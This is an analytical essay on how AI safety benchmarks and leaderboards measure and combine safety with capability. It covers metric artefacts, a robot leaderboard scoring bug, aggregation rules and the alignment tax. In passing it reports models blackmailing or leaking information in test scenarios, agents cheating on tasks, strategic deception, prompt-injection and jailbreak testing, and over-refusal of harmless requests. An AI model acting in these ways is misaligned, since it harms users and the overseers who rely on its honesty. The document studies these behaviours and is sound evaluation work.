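In the version that Wang and colleagues used, 301 of the 571 records (52.7%) are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.690. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. o3-mini labeled 97% of the safe records as safe, more than any other model, but its F1 was only 0.702 because it missed more of the unsafe ones.

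Whether R-Judge tracks capability depends on which metric one takes from the same set of answers:

| R-Judge metric | What it rewards | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Catching unsafe records without too many false alarms | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on safe and unsafe records, averaged | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Specificity | Clearing harmless records | 0.16 | 0.07 |

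The correlation also depends on which models are tested. In the first nine that Wang and colleagues tested, specificity had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, but in the full set of 20 it was 0.16. Their first seven models also showed an apparent trade-off between specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models it was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A capabilities correlation is therefore specific to a metric and a sample of models, and a small sample can easily produce a large one.

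Wang and colleagues then tested models in fictional scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. The correlation weakened to −0.16 across 40 models when they added 19 newer ones, and was 0.07 among those 19 alone. On a jailbreak test, the correlation went from 0.08 to 0.34. The intervals for both changes include zero, so the results are weak evidence that the relationship has shifted over time. They better support the claim that the 2024 pattern doesn't automatically carry over to newer models.

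Companies seem to differ more than capability alone would predict. At similar levels of capability, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. OpenAI's more capable models tended to behave better in these scenarios (a correlation of 0.59), while each more capable Mistral model behaved worse (−1.00). These correlations are very rough because they cover only eight OpenAI models and four Mistral models. Still, the gaps between similarly capable models are hard to explain if the scenarios only measure capability, although the exam questions may have missed some skill that matters for agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), based on a large public competition to attack AI agents, also found that more capable models weren't necessarily more robust.

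Wang and colleagues describe their whole analysis as exploratory because they ran each model only once per benchmark and planned some tests after seeing earlier results. This caution doesn't apply to the finding about F1, which follows from arithmetic.

### Scores that depend on the judge or the service

Some safety scores vary for reasons that have little to do with safety or capability. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated five benchmarks of harmful requests into their prompts and scoring methods, then scored the replies of 13 openly available models with all 25 combinations. The scoring method from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark rated 97% of the replies to that benchmark's prompts unsafe. The method from JailbreakBench rated 12% of the same replies unsafe, because it counts a reply as unsafe only if it contains specific harmful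 details.

Changing the scoring method moved a typical model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (median standard deviation 0.155 versus 0.099), but this is only suggestive because it held for eight of the 13 models. The rankings are more informative. A few models stayed near the top or bottom under every combination of prompts and scoring method, but those in the middle moved widely, and one trained for financial work moved across nine places. If a new scoring method can reorder the middle of the table, it can also change the correlation between safety scores and capabilities.

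A safety score can measure a company's filters rather than its model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00, but only because filters on their companies' services blocked the prompts before the models could respond. Customers who use those services do get that protection, but the scores don't show how the models themselves behave.

### Too weak to do harm

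AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that completed three of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score on AgentHarm, 0.89 out of 1. It was also the second-weakest on GPQA, and on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. The AgentHarm score alone doesn't show whether Llama-3.1-8B refused the harmful tasks or tried them and failed. Across models, the score had a correlation of 0.69 with how often another AI judge classified their responses as refusals, so refusals probably explain much of the score but not all of it.

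The same model's safety score can depend heavily on how invalid output is counted. InjecAgent, another of the four benchmarks, hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads and checks whether the agent follows them. Llama-3.1-8B produced valid output for only 116 of the 300 test items, and it resisted 32% of the attacks in those 116. The figure is 74% if all the invalid outputs count as safe and 12% if they all count as successful attacks. More capable models tended to produce more valid output, so counting invalid output as safe would give weak models an advantage.

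This may also explain a discrepancy in the 2024 results. Ren and colleagues say that their findings generally change little when they use base models instead of chat models. On the three jailbreak tests, however, the correlations were between −62% and −79% for base models, compared with −28% to −43% for chat models. Base models haven't had the training that teaches chatbots to refuse, so a weak base model may fail to give usable instructions for a crime mainly because it can't write them.

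Training an agent to be safe can make it incompetent. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that agents trained to resist malicious instructions failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for versions without that training. They failed before reading any outside material, so they weren't reacting to a suspected attack. Some refused to use their tools, and others produced commands that didn't work. The same failures that keep such an agent from doing its job will often keep it from following an attacker's instructions, much as the four-legged Safety Gym robots stayed within their limit on safety violations without learning the task.

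### A robot leaderboard that charged for success

Capability can also make a model look less safe when nothing unsafe has happened. VLA-Arena is a public leaderboard for vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and written instructions. It lists each model's success rate beside its average safety cost, and readers take a lower cost to mean a safer robot. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) found that the leaderboard's released scoring code added safety cost for objects that hadn't fallen.

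The code checks whether an object has fallen by comparing its position at the end of a run with a stored starting position. In two of the three task groups that use this check, the stored position was often wrong. For objects such as bottles and mugs in the static group, it was about 7 centimetres too high, so an object resting normally on the table appeared to have dropped. For teapots in the group with moving obstacles, the code stored the orientation from a random layout that the benchmark then replaced, so an untouched teapot could appear to have turned.

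That error alone would have raised every robot's penalty. But the code also checked for fallen objects only when a robot completed its task. A robot that ran out of time received no penalty for falls, whether real or falsely recorded, so more capable robots were wrongly penalized more often because they finished more tasks.

Jiang ran the code on a robot that never moved, to separate the fault from the robots' behaviour. The code reported falls in 87% of the teapot trials and in all 1,950 trials with static objects. A newer version reported none in 5,720 trials on the same set of objects. VLA-Arena's developers had introduced that version in July 2026 and labelled it a bug fix that wouldn't break anything, without documenting the changes to the safety checks.

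Jiang then recorded two models, π₀ and SmolVLA, on five tasks with moving obstacles, and scored the same recordings with both versions:

| | π₀ | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 89% | 36% |
| Released code: cost per successful run | 7.08 | 10.23 |
| Released code: cost per failed run | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| **Released code: average cost** | **6.36** | **3.92** |
| Newer code: cost per successful run | 0.39 | 0.36 |
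| Newer code: cost per failed run | 6.96 | 23.71 |
| **Newer code: average cost** | **1.08** | **15.30** |

SmolVLA looks safer by 2.44 points with the released code, but π₀ looks safer by 14.22 points with the newer code, although the robots behaved the same way. The released figures are an example of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a comparison. SmolVLA had a higher average penalty than π₀ in successful runs and a slightly higher one in failed runs, yet its overall average was lower because it failed so often and failed runs received almost no penalty. When Jiang removed the penalty for falls, the gap went from 2.44 to −0.15, indistinguishable from zero.

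Most of the gap in the released results came from the two tasks with teapots, so a different set of tasks might not have produced a reversal. However, the false charge is predictable. Jiang used the motionless robot to estimate the false charge per success on a harder set of tasks, then tested three models on them. For all three, the actual charge was within 8% of the estimate.

### How many entries does the fault affect?

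The leaderboard doesn't record which version of the code produced each result, but another fault in the released code is visible in the scores. On one set of tasks, that code includes a safety rule that every robot breaks, because the object it refers to has no physical surface in the simulator. The code adds 10 points to the cost for this, again only after a success. The average cost on those tasks is therefore exactly ten times the success rate, so a model that succeeds 60% of the time has a cost of 6. The newer code doesn't produce this pattern.

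Of the 30 leaderboard entries, 26 are compatible with the released code. This doesn't prove that the code produced them, but all 14 versions in that family of code contain the false fall check. Anyone who installed VLA-Arena as a standard Python package at the time of the audit, in November 2026, still got that check too.

On that set of tasks, the safety column is the success column multiplied by ten. Ranking models by success and by safety there would give a correlation of exactly −100%, and a reader might conclude that more capable robots are more dangerous. Jiang's audit thus gives another reason to be careful with negative correlations, including the ones from 2024, because a plausible explanation of why capable systems are riskier can fit a fault in the scoring code as well as it fits a real effect.

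### The newer code may not measure safety either

Jiang warns against treating the newer code as correct. It adds cost for fallen objects whether the robot succeeds or fails, which removes the old bias, but nearly all of the 14-point gap between π₀ and SmolVLA comes from failed runs. Failed runs last 300 steps, about three times as long as a typical successful run, and the code adds cost at every step in which the gripper touches an obstacle. A robot that fails therefore has more time to accumulate cost, so the newer code may penalise incompetence much as the released code penalised success.

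Some of that cost reflects real disturbance to obstacles. In 79% of the SmolVLA runs where only the newer code recorded a contact cost, an obstacle moved more than 2 centimetres or tilted by at least 30 degrees, compared with 6% in a control check. SmolVLA's failed runs also had more than three times the cost of π₀'s, though both lasted equally long. But nobody has established that pushing an obstacle 2 centimetres is dangerous, or that ten such pushes are ten times worse than one.

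Jiang had planned to ask people whether they agreed with the code's judgments, but used two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 instead. On recordings where the two versions of the code disagreed, the copies agreed with the newer version more often. The main test, of whether the code often labels safe behaviour unsafe, was inconclusive. The two copies also tended to make the same mistakes, so their agreement with each other is only weak evidence that they were right.

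## How do public leaderboards combine safety with capability?

Publishers of safety scores must decide how far to combine them with each other and with capability scores. Public leaderboards for current language models differ widely. Some average all their safety scores into one index, some give each hazard its own table, and one expresses the strength of a model's safeguards in dollars. The choice matters to developers because it determines which improvements raise a model's rank.

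### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, introduced its Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* on December 1, 2026. The index combines five tests. Four are public, and the company wrote the fifth to check whether common techniques can get around a model's refusals. For each type of harm, the index covers both harmful and harmless requests. The refusal rate is the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses, and the compliance rate is the percentage of harmless ones it answers. The index is a mean of the two rates, weighted toward refusals.

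If a leaderboard scored only refusals, a model that refused everything would come first with 100%. Adding a capability index would expose that model, because it would also refuse to do arithmetic, but it wouldn't expose a model that refuses only on sensitive subjects. Such a model could refuse every question about infections or passwords, including those from nurses and network administrators, and still do well on coding and maths. Testing models on harmless requests about the same subjects reveals this. Artificial Analysis also charts the refusal rate alone against capability, and the overcautious model would look ideal on that chart.

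### How much should a refusal count?

Take two imaginary models. Model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones. Model B refuses 85% and answers 95%. If *w* is the weight on refusals in an ordinary weighted mean, their scores are

A: 95*w* + 70(1 − *w*) = 70 + 25*w*

B: 85*w* + 95(1 − *w*) = 95 − 10*w*

These are equal when 35*w* = 25, so *w* is about 0.71. B leads below that weight and A leads above it. A model that refuses everything scores 100*w*, and one that answers everything scores 100(1 − *w*). Including them gives four possible winners:

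| Weight on refusals | Highest score |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | The model that answers everything |
| 6% to 71% | Model B |
| 71% to 93% | Model A |
| Above 93% | The model that refuses everything |

A mean is "refusal-weighted" if refusal gets more than 50% of the weight. Depending on the exact weight, a leaderboard described this way could rank A, B or a useless model first.

The right weight depends partly on how often people make harmful requests, which a test set doesn't measure. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests on a sensitive subject are harmful. A answers 5 of the 100 harmful requests and B answers 15. Of the 9,900 harmless ones, A refuses 2,970 and B refuses 495. Choosing A therefore prevents ten harmful answers but adds 2,475 refusals of harmless requests, or about 250 for each harmful answer prevented. That may be worthwhile if the subject is nerve agents but not if it is shoplifting.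 Artificial Analysis limits its first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, which makes it easier to defend weighting refusals heavily.

### What the Safety Index tests, and who helped

The company tests closed models through their developers' services, including any filters those services apply. It runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines without separate safety filters. It does this to simulate a motivated wrongdoer, who could also run the model without them.

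The index compares a closed developer's whole service with an open model alone, which is a sensible way to measure what a determined person could obtain. The comparison is less useful to a hospital that plans to run an open model behind a good filter. It also creates different incentives, because a closed developer can raise its score by improving a filter alone, while an open developer has to change the model.

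NVIDIA and Microsoft helped develop the list of risks that accompanies the index, with support from 24 other organisations. Several of these partners, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, AI21 and NAVER, make language models. The list has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. The first version of the index covers offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. Artificial Analysis plans to add such areas later.

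Starting with the clearest cases is reasonable, and partners said those harms concerned them most. But this means that companies with models to sell had a say in which failures count first. The current index does not penalize a model for flattering its users or steering them towards purchases.

On the day of the launch, NVIDIA also announced a toolkit called Model Risk Bench. According to IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), it combines shared risk definitions, tests and extra training techniques so that a company can find a model's weaknesses, train against them and retest it. This should help developers fix real faults, but it also makes improvement easiest on the risks the toolkit defines. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that this will draw effort away from risks that nobody scores.

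A developer could inflate its score on the safety axis more easily than on the capability axis by training on published test questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October, which weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally. Private questions or answers account for 60% of the weight in that index, whereas four of the five tests in the Safety Index are public.

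### Three rankings on one dashboard

The dashboard that the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* presented in late 2025 keeps capability and risk apart. The Center, a non-profit, ranks models on text, on vision and on risk. The text and vision rankings each average five tests. The Risk Index averages six, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer:

| Test | What raises a model's risk score |
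|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | Giving useful answers to biology questions that could serve good or bad ends |
| Agent Red Teaming | Giving in to attempts to get round its safeguards |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | Being overconfident on hard academic questions |
| MASK | Giving deliberately false answers under pressure |
| Machiavelli | Deceiving strategically in text-based scenarios |
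| TextQuests Harm | Choosing harmful actions in text adventure games |

At the launch, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on text and vision but ninth on risk. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second on both capability measures and had the lowest risk score, 33.6. Readers could see that the most capable model was far from the safest, which a single average would have obscured. Both models are now a year old, so the example only illustrates the format.

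Within the Risk Index, however, a better score on one kind of safety can still offset a worse score on another. Each of the six tests has equal weight, so a developer can take 5 points off the index either by lowering a model's overconfidence score by 30 points or by improving its resistance to jailbreaks by 30 points. Few people would consider these equally important, and the first may well be easier. None of the tests measures whether the model answers harmless requests, so excessive caution could show up only in the other two rankings.

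The two organisations also classify safety and capability differently. The Center counts overconfidence on exam questions as a risk, while Artificial Analysis gives 5% of its Intelligence Index to a measure of how well models avoid making up answers. A developer who reduces a model's false claims therefore improves its safety score on one site and its capability score on the other.

### A separate table for each hazard

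*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security start-up Gray Swan, goes further in keeping scores apart by reporting results for 17 safety benchmarks separately. Gray Swan writes the test items itself and keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data.

Gray Swan's benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tests each agent in 25 scenarios, calculates the share of runs in which it cheated in each scenario, and averages those shares. The table covers 20 models, including four released in November 2026. Among those four, the rate ranges from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, with Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%.

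Even a table about a single hazard averages results across scenarios. An agent that cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario gets the same score as one that always cheats in two of 25 scenarios and never in the rest. A company that knew about those two scenarios could avoid using the second agent in them, but it would have to monitor the first agent everywhere.

The 17 tables would be hard to combine into one meaningful score. The chemical weapons benchmark reports the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards, which is 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Adding that to its 8.0% for cheating would produce a number with no clear meaning. The chemical and biological tables also cover 54 models, while the cheating table covers 20, so averaging whatever results exist would compare models on different tests. Some models can be compared without an average. GPT-6.2 Astra has lower rates than Gemini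 4 Neon on chemical misuse (1.4%), biological misuse (2.9%) and cheating, so it would rank as safer on those three under any weighting.

Even when a leaderboard keeps its tables separate, other people can summarise them. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open-weight models fared worst. That may fairly describe the tracker as a whole, but it leaves out wide differences among closed models, such as the gap in cheating between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

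Outsiders can't check private questions. Jiang found the fault in VLA-Arena's robot scores by running the leaderboard's published code, and nobody outside Gray Swan could do the same with its private questions. Readers have to rely on the company's published methods and its independence policy. This reliance matters a little more because Gray Swan is one of the Safety Index's partners, and its tracker includes results for a version of an NVIDIA model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet".

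### Putting a price on safeguards

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) ranks four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat their safeguards reliably. FAR.AI, a non-profit, published the ranking in July alongside a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first because FAR.AI found no reliable way past either model's safeguards and put the likely cost above $14,000. Defeating the safeguards cost less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for Grok 4.5, which came last.

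Dollars make the gap easier to understand than percentages do. The strongest two models cost at least 240 times as much to defeat as the weakest, and that ratio doesn't depend on which other models are in the table. But the figures assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools, so a more skilled attacker might pay less. FAR.AI describes them as a measure of difficulty rather than a market price. The top figure is a lower bound, so it can't be used to rank the two leaders or to measure how much either has improved.

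FAR.AI argues that security depends on the weakest model people can reach, because someone refused by one model can try another. If three models each cost $14,000 to defeat and a fourth costs $58, the average is over $10,000, but an attacker needs to spend only $58, so the minimum is the right summary of this risk. Ranking models by the cost to defeat them gives the weakest developer the strongest public reason to improve. But the ranking doesn't measure helpfulness, so a model that refused everything would rank first.

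### What each rule rewards

These leaderboards combine two scores in several ways, or make it easy for readers to do so. The next table applies six of these methods to Model A, Model B and the model that refuses everything. The last column shows the change that would help A's developer most.

| Rule | A | B | Refuses everything | Best change for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 95 | 85 | **100** | Refuse more harmful requests |
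| Equal-weight mean | 82.5 | **90** | 50 | Either, equally |
| Mean with 75% on refusals | **88.8** | 87.5 | 75 | Refuse more harmful requests |
| Harmonic mean | 80.6 | **89.7** | 0 | Answer more harmless requests |
| Lower of the two scores | 70 | **85** | 0 | Answer more harmless requests |
| At least 90% refusals, then rank by answers | **70** | Excluded | 0 | Answer more harmless requests |

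A weighted mean lets one score offset the other at a constant rate. With 75% of the weight on refusals, a developer can raise a model's combined score by making it refuse one more percentage point of harmful requests, as long as the share of harmless requests it answers falls by less than three points. The rate stays the same even when the model already refuses nearly everything.

The harmonic mean makes it harder to offset a bad score with a good one. For two scores *x* and *y* it is 2*xy*/(*x* + *y*), which falls to zero if either score does. HiveTrace uses it on a leaderboard for guardrails, which filter a model's inputs or outputs. The leaderboard combines the share of safe content that a guardrail lets through with the share of harmful content that it catches. It then takes the harmonic mean of the results across related test sets, so that a good result on an easy set can't hide a poor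 one on a hard set. For Model A, another point on answering harmless requests raises the harmonic mean about 1.8 times as much as another point on refusing harmful ones, because answering is its weaker side. Taking the lower of the two scores instead gives no credit for improving the higher one.

A minimum threshold rewards a developer only for reaching it, so small differences near it can decide which model wins. If the threshold were 85% instead of 90%, Model B would qualify and win. As a partial remedy for search systems, *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) suggests holding several competitions with different limits on delay or cost, suited to phones or data centres. A safety leaderboard could similarly set a stricter threshold for chatbots open to the public than for tools that only trained staff can use.

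A Pareto chart plots safety scores against capability scores and leaves readers to decide how to weigh them. Its frontier consists of the models that no other model dominates, meaning that no other model does at least as well on both scores and better on one. A model can therefore be on the frontier by doing very well on one score, even if it does badly on the other. For example, a model that refuses everything is on the frontier because no other model refuses as much.

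The chart can also show models that a weighted mean would never put first. Suppose Model C refuses 88% of harmful requests and answers 84% of harmless ones. Neither A nor B dominates it. Its score is 84 + 4*w*, which beats B only when *w* is above 0.79 and beats A only when *w* is below 0.67, so no weight puts C first. With a threshold of 88% refusals, it does come first. A developer who wants to rank first by weighted mean may therefore do better with a lopsided model than with a balanced one.

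### Estimating the exchange rate

Someone still has to choose the weights for a mean. Ma and colleagues designed their composite score, the Dynascore, to estimate a starting point for that choice from the models on their leaderboard.

They did this because a simpler method gave strange results. It expressed each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the average. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a dummy model that always gave the same answer averaged 0.10, ahead of the language model T5 at −0.07. T5 had twice the dummy's performance score, but it used an unusual amount of memory.

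The Dynascore calculation has four steps:

1. Turn every metric into something that people want more of. Memory used, for example, becomes memory saved.
2. Sort the models by performance. For each neighbouring pair, divide the difference in the other metric by the difference in performance, ignoring minus signs.
3. Average these ratios to get the exchange rate, which estimates how much of the metric developers give up for one point of performance.
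4. Divide each model's score on the metric by the exchange rate, then take the weighted mean.

We can apply this to Alder, Birch and Cedar, the imaginary chatbots with capability scores of 90, 72 and 68 and safety scores of 70, 82 and 80. Alder and Birch differ by 12 points of safety and 18 of capability, a ratio of 0.67. Birch and Cedar differ by 2 and 4 points, a ratio of 0.5. The exchange rate is the average of the two ratios, 0.58, so one point of safety is worth about 1.7 points of capability. With equal weights on safety and capability, Birch scores 106.3 and Alder 105.0, whereas Alder scored higher with a plain mean.

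Suppose a fourth chatbot, Dogwood, enters with 60 for capability and 40 for safety. It is worse than the other three on both, so no one would choose it. But Cedar and Dogwood differ by 40 points of safety and 8 of capability, a ratio of 5, which raises the exchange rate to 2.06, so a point of safety is now worth about half a point of capability. Alder scores 62.0 and Birch 55.9, so Alder wins, although neither chatbot has changed.

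Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the score changes as models join the leaderboard, and that when one model beats another on both metrics, the formula relies on an assumed trade-off that nobody observed. They see the rates as defaults for users to adjust. This works well enough for speed and memory, since an engineer knows how much memory a device has.

The method suits safety less well because it estimates the value of safety from the tradeoffs developers have been willing to make. If developers neglect safety, giving up a lot of it for small gains in capability, the ratios rise and each point of safety counts for less on the leaderboard.

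### When a weak entry changes the winner

A leaderboard can avoid exchange rates by combining the models' ranks on each test instead of their scores. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which tests are the voters and models are the candidates. They call such benchmarks ordinal and those that average the scores cardinal.

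Averaging ranks avoids the problem of units, but the winner can then depend on which other models are entered. Models A and B each come first on one measure and second on the other, so their average ranks tie at 1.5. If a Model D enters that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, it pushes B down to third on refusals, and A wins with 1.5 against 2. If a Model E enters instead, with 80% on both measures, it pushes A down to third on harmless answers, and B wins. A beats D on both measures and B beats E on both, so neither new model is worth choosing, yet either one breaks the tie. A developer with several models could in principle submit a weak one to help a strong one.

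Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same thing in real results. They used HELM's data on 23 language models across the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam, with metrics such as accuracy, response time and output length. In 44 subjects, adding a model could reverse the order of two others. In world history, adding Llama-2, which was inaccurate but fairly quick, dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

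Comparing each pair of models by majority vote across metrics can also fail to produce a winner. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so every model lost to another. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched many sets of three metrics, so the figure shows that cycles are easy to find but is weaker evidence of how often a typical leaderboard would have one. The metrics also measured accuracy and efficiency, not safety.

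With only two columns, majority voting can't produce a cycle like this, but it can produce ties that don't fit any ranking. Alder ties with both Birch and Cedar because it wins one column and loses the other against each, yet Birch beats Cedar in both columns.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no clever rule can remove every difficulty of this kind. With at least three models and two metrics, no method of combining ranks can meet all of these conditions:

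- It produces a consistent ranking for every possible set of votes.
- It puts one model above another whenever every metric does.
- It doesn't simply copy one metric.
- It orders any two models using only how the metrics rank those two.

Average rank fails the last condition and majority voting fails the first. The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted mean with fixed weights, because the mean uses the size of the scores, but someone has to decide how much a point on each score counts.

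Arrow's result covers every possible set of votes, but real metrics may produce more orderly rankings. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting works if the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. A line from the most permissive chatbot to the most cautious might have this property. In their data, the condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they examined (41%). A leaderboard's publisher could check this before combining any ranks.

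Zhang and Hardt measured diversity, which is how much a benchmark's tests disagree about the order of the models, and sensitivity, which is how much the final ranking moves after changes that ought to be irrelevant. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), the software for this work, gives adding weak models as an example of such a change. Across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, the more diverse ones were more sensitive. This is a problem for leaderboards that merge safety with capability, because a safety column is most informative when it orders the models differently from the capability column, and that is also when the combined ranking is likely to be least stable.

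### Should safety have its own leaderboard?

The main reason to keep safety separate is that capability keeps rising. In an equal-weight mean, a model that gains 10 points of capability can lose 10 points of safety and keep the same score. If that happened with each new release, readers who looked only at the total would miss the decline in safety, which a separate safety leaderboard would show.

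Reporting safety separately also makes the tests easier to update. When Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, it added two tests, upgraded three and removed three. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. If safety had been part of the same number, readers would have found it hard to tell whether any model had become safer. Safety tests also become less useful over time. XSTest pairs harmless requests with dangerous ones that look similar. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists it as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models well.

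A separate safety leaderboard can still set a low standard. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a safety-only benchmark called AILuminate, which grades chatbots relative to a set of accessible models. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* page warns that a good grade indicates lower risk than those models but doesn't mean a system is free of risk. Relative grades give developers a reason to keep up with their rivals, but a chatbot with poor safety can earn a good grade if its rivals are also poor.

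The strongest objection to a separate safety leaderboard is that people may not look at it, and a similar worry motivated HELM's original design. A safety-only leaderboard can also favour models that are safe because they are unhelpful. Kaiyom and colleagues addressed this by including XSTest among the five tests in HELM Safety, so that models lost points for refusing harmless requests.

Their solution seems right, because refusing a nurse's question is a failure of judgment about safety, whereas failing a coding test isn't. It is probably best to plot a safety score that includes harmless requests on the same chart as a capability score, without ever adding the two together. One of the charts that Artificial Analysis published with its Safety Index does this, so customers can see both scores in one place. The chart still needs a breakdown by type of harm, since a model that refuses all requests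 about self-harm and 80% of requests about weapons can have the same overall refusal rate as one that refuses 90% of both.

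## Which language-model safety methods does joint reporting favour?

A joint table shows the gain in safety beside the alignment tax, which is the capability a model loses when it is made safer, so it probably favours methods that make models safer with little loss of capability. Much recent work on language models has gone into such methods, but the companies that run these models would want a small alignment tax even if nobody published a joint table.

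### How researchers measure the tax

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested the common worry that aligning a model would make it weaker. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits them with the first study of this effect, known as the alignment tax. Their safety method was a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They compared models' scores with and without the prompt, using models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

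On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made small models worse but made the two largest noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered scores for models of all sizes, though changing the question format affected scores far more. Askell and colleagues concluded that this method did little harm to large models' performance and warned that stronger interventions might do more.

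*SAVeR²* (2026) gives a formal definition for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. If *J*(θ₀) is a model's reasoning score before safety training and *J*(θ) is its score afterwards, the tax is

max(0, *J*(θ₀) − *J*(θ)).

There is therefore no tax if the model improves. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, but whether safety training always causes a loss is an open question.

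Calculating the tax requires a model's score from before its safety training. Public leaderboards mostly list finished models, so readers can't calculate the tax from them. It appears mainly in research papers, because researchers have both versions of the model. Many researchers now present a small tax as part of their achievement. *SAVeR²*, for example, describes a method meant to improve safety without reducing general capability.

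### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward

One way to keep the tax low is to train a model for helpfulness and harmlessness together, as Yuntao Bai and colleagues did in 2022 using human feedback. According to Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, early work of this kind mixed or reweighted the two goals. Too much weight on harmlessness led to over-refusal, and too much on helpfulness led models to give dangerous details. Safe RLHF later set a limit on harm, using the Lagrangian method from safe reinforcement learning.

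Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, wanted to replace training that taught models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. As an example of how that training could fail, they give two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the reply instead of the apparent intent behind the request. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which each reply earns the reward

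*r* = *h* × *s*.

Here *s* is a safety score from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with OpenAI's policy, and *h* is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. A reply can earn helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and suggesting something safer. These invented scores show what the formula rewards:

| Reply to a borderline request | Safety | Helpfulness | Product | Equal-weight mean |
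|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, dangerous answer | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Flat refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| General advice and safer alternatives | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Multiplying the scores ensures that a dangerous answer scores low however helpful it is. It also leaves a flat refusal with a score near zero, which strongly rewards finding something useful to say. But the reply with a minor violation scores higher than the fully safe one, so the formula is looser than the stated aim of maximising helpfulness while strictly following the policy. Graders would have to score minor violations below 0.6 to reverse that order.

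To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They gave both versions about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users and collected four replies to each prompt. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. On malicious requests overall, its safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

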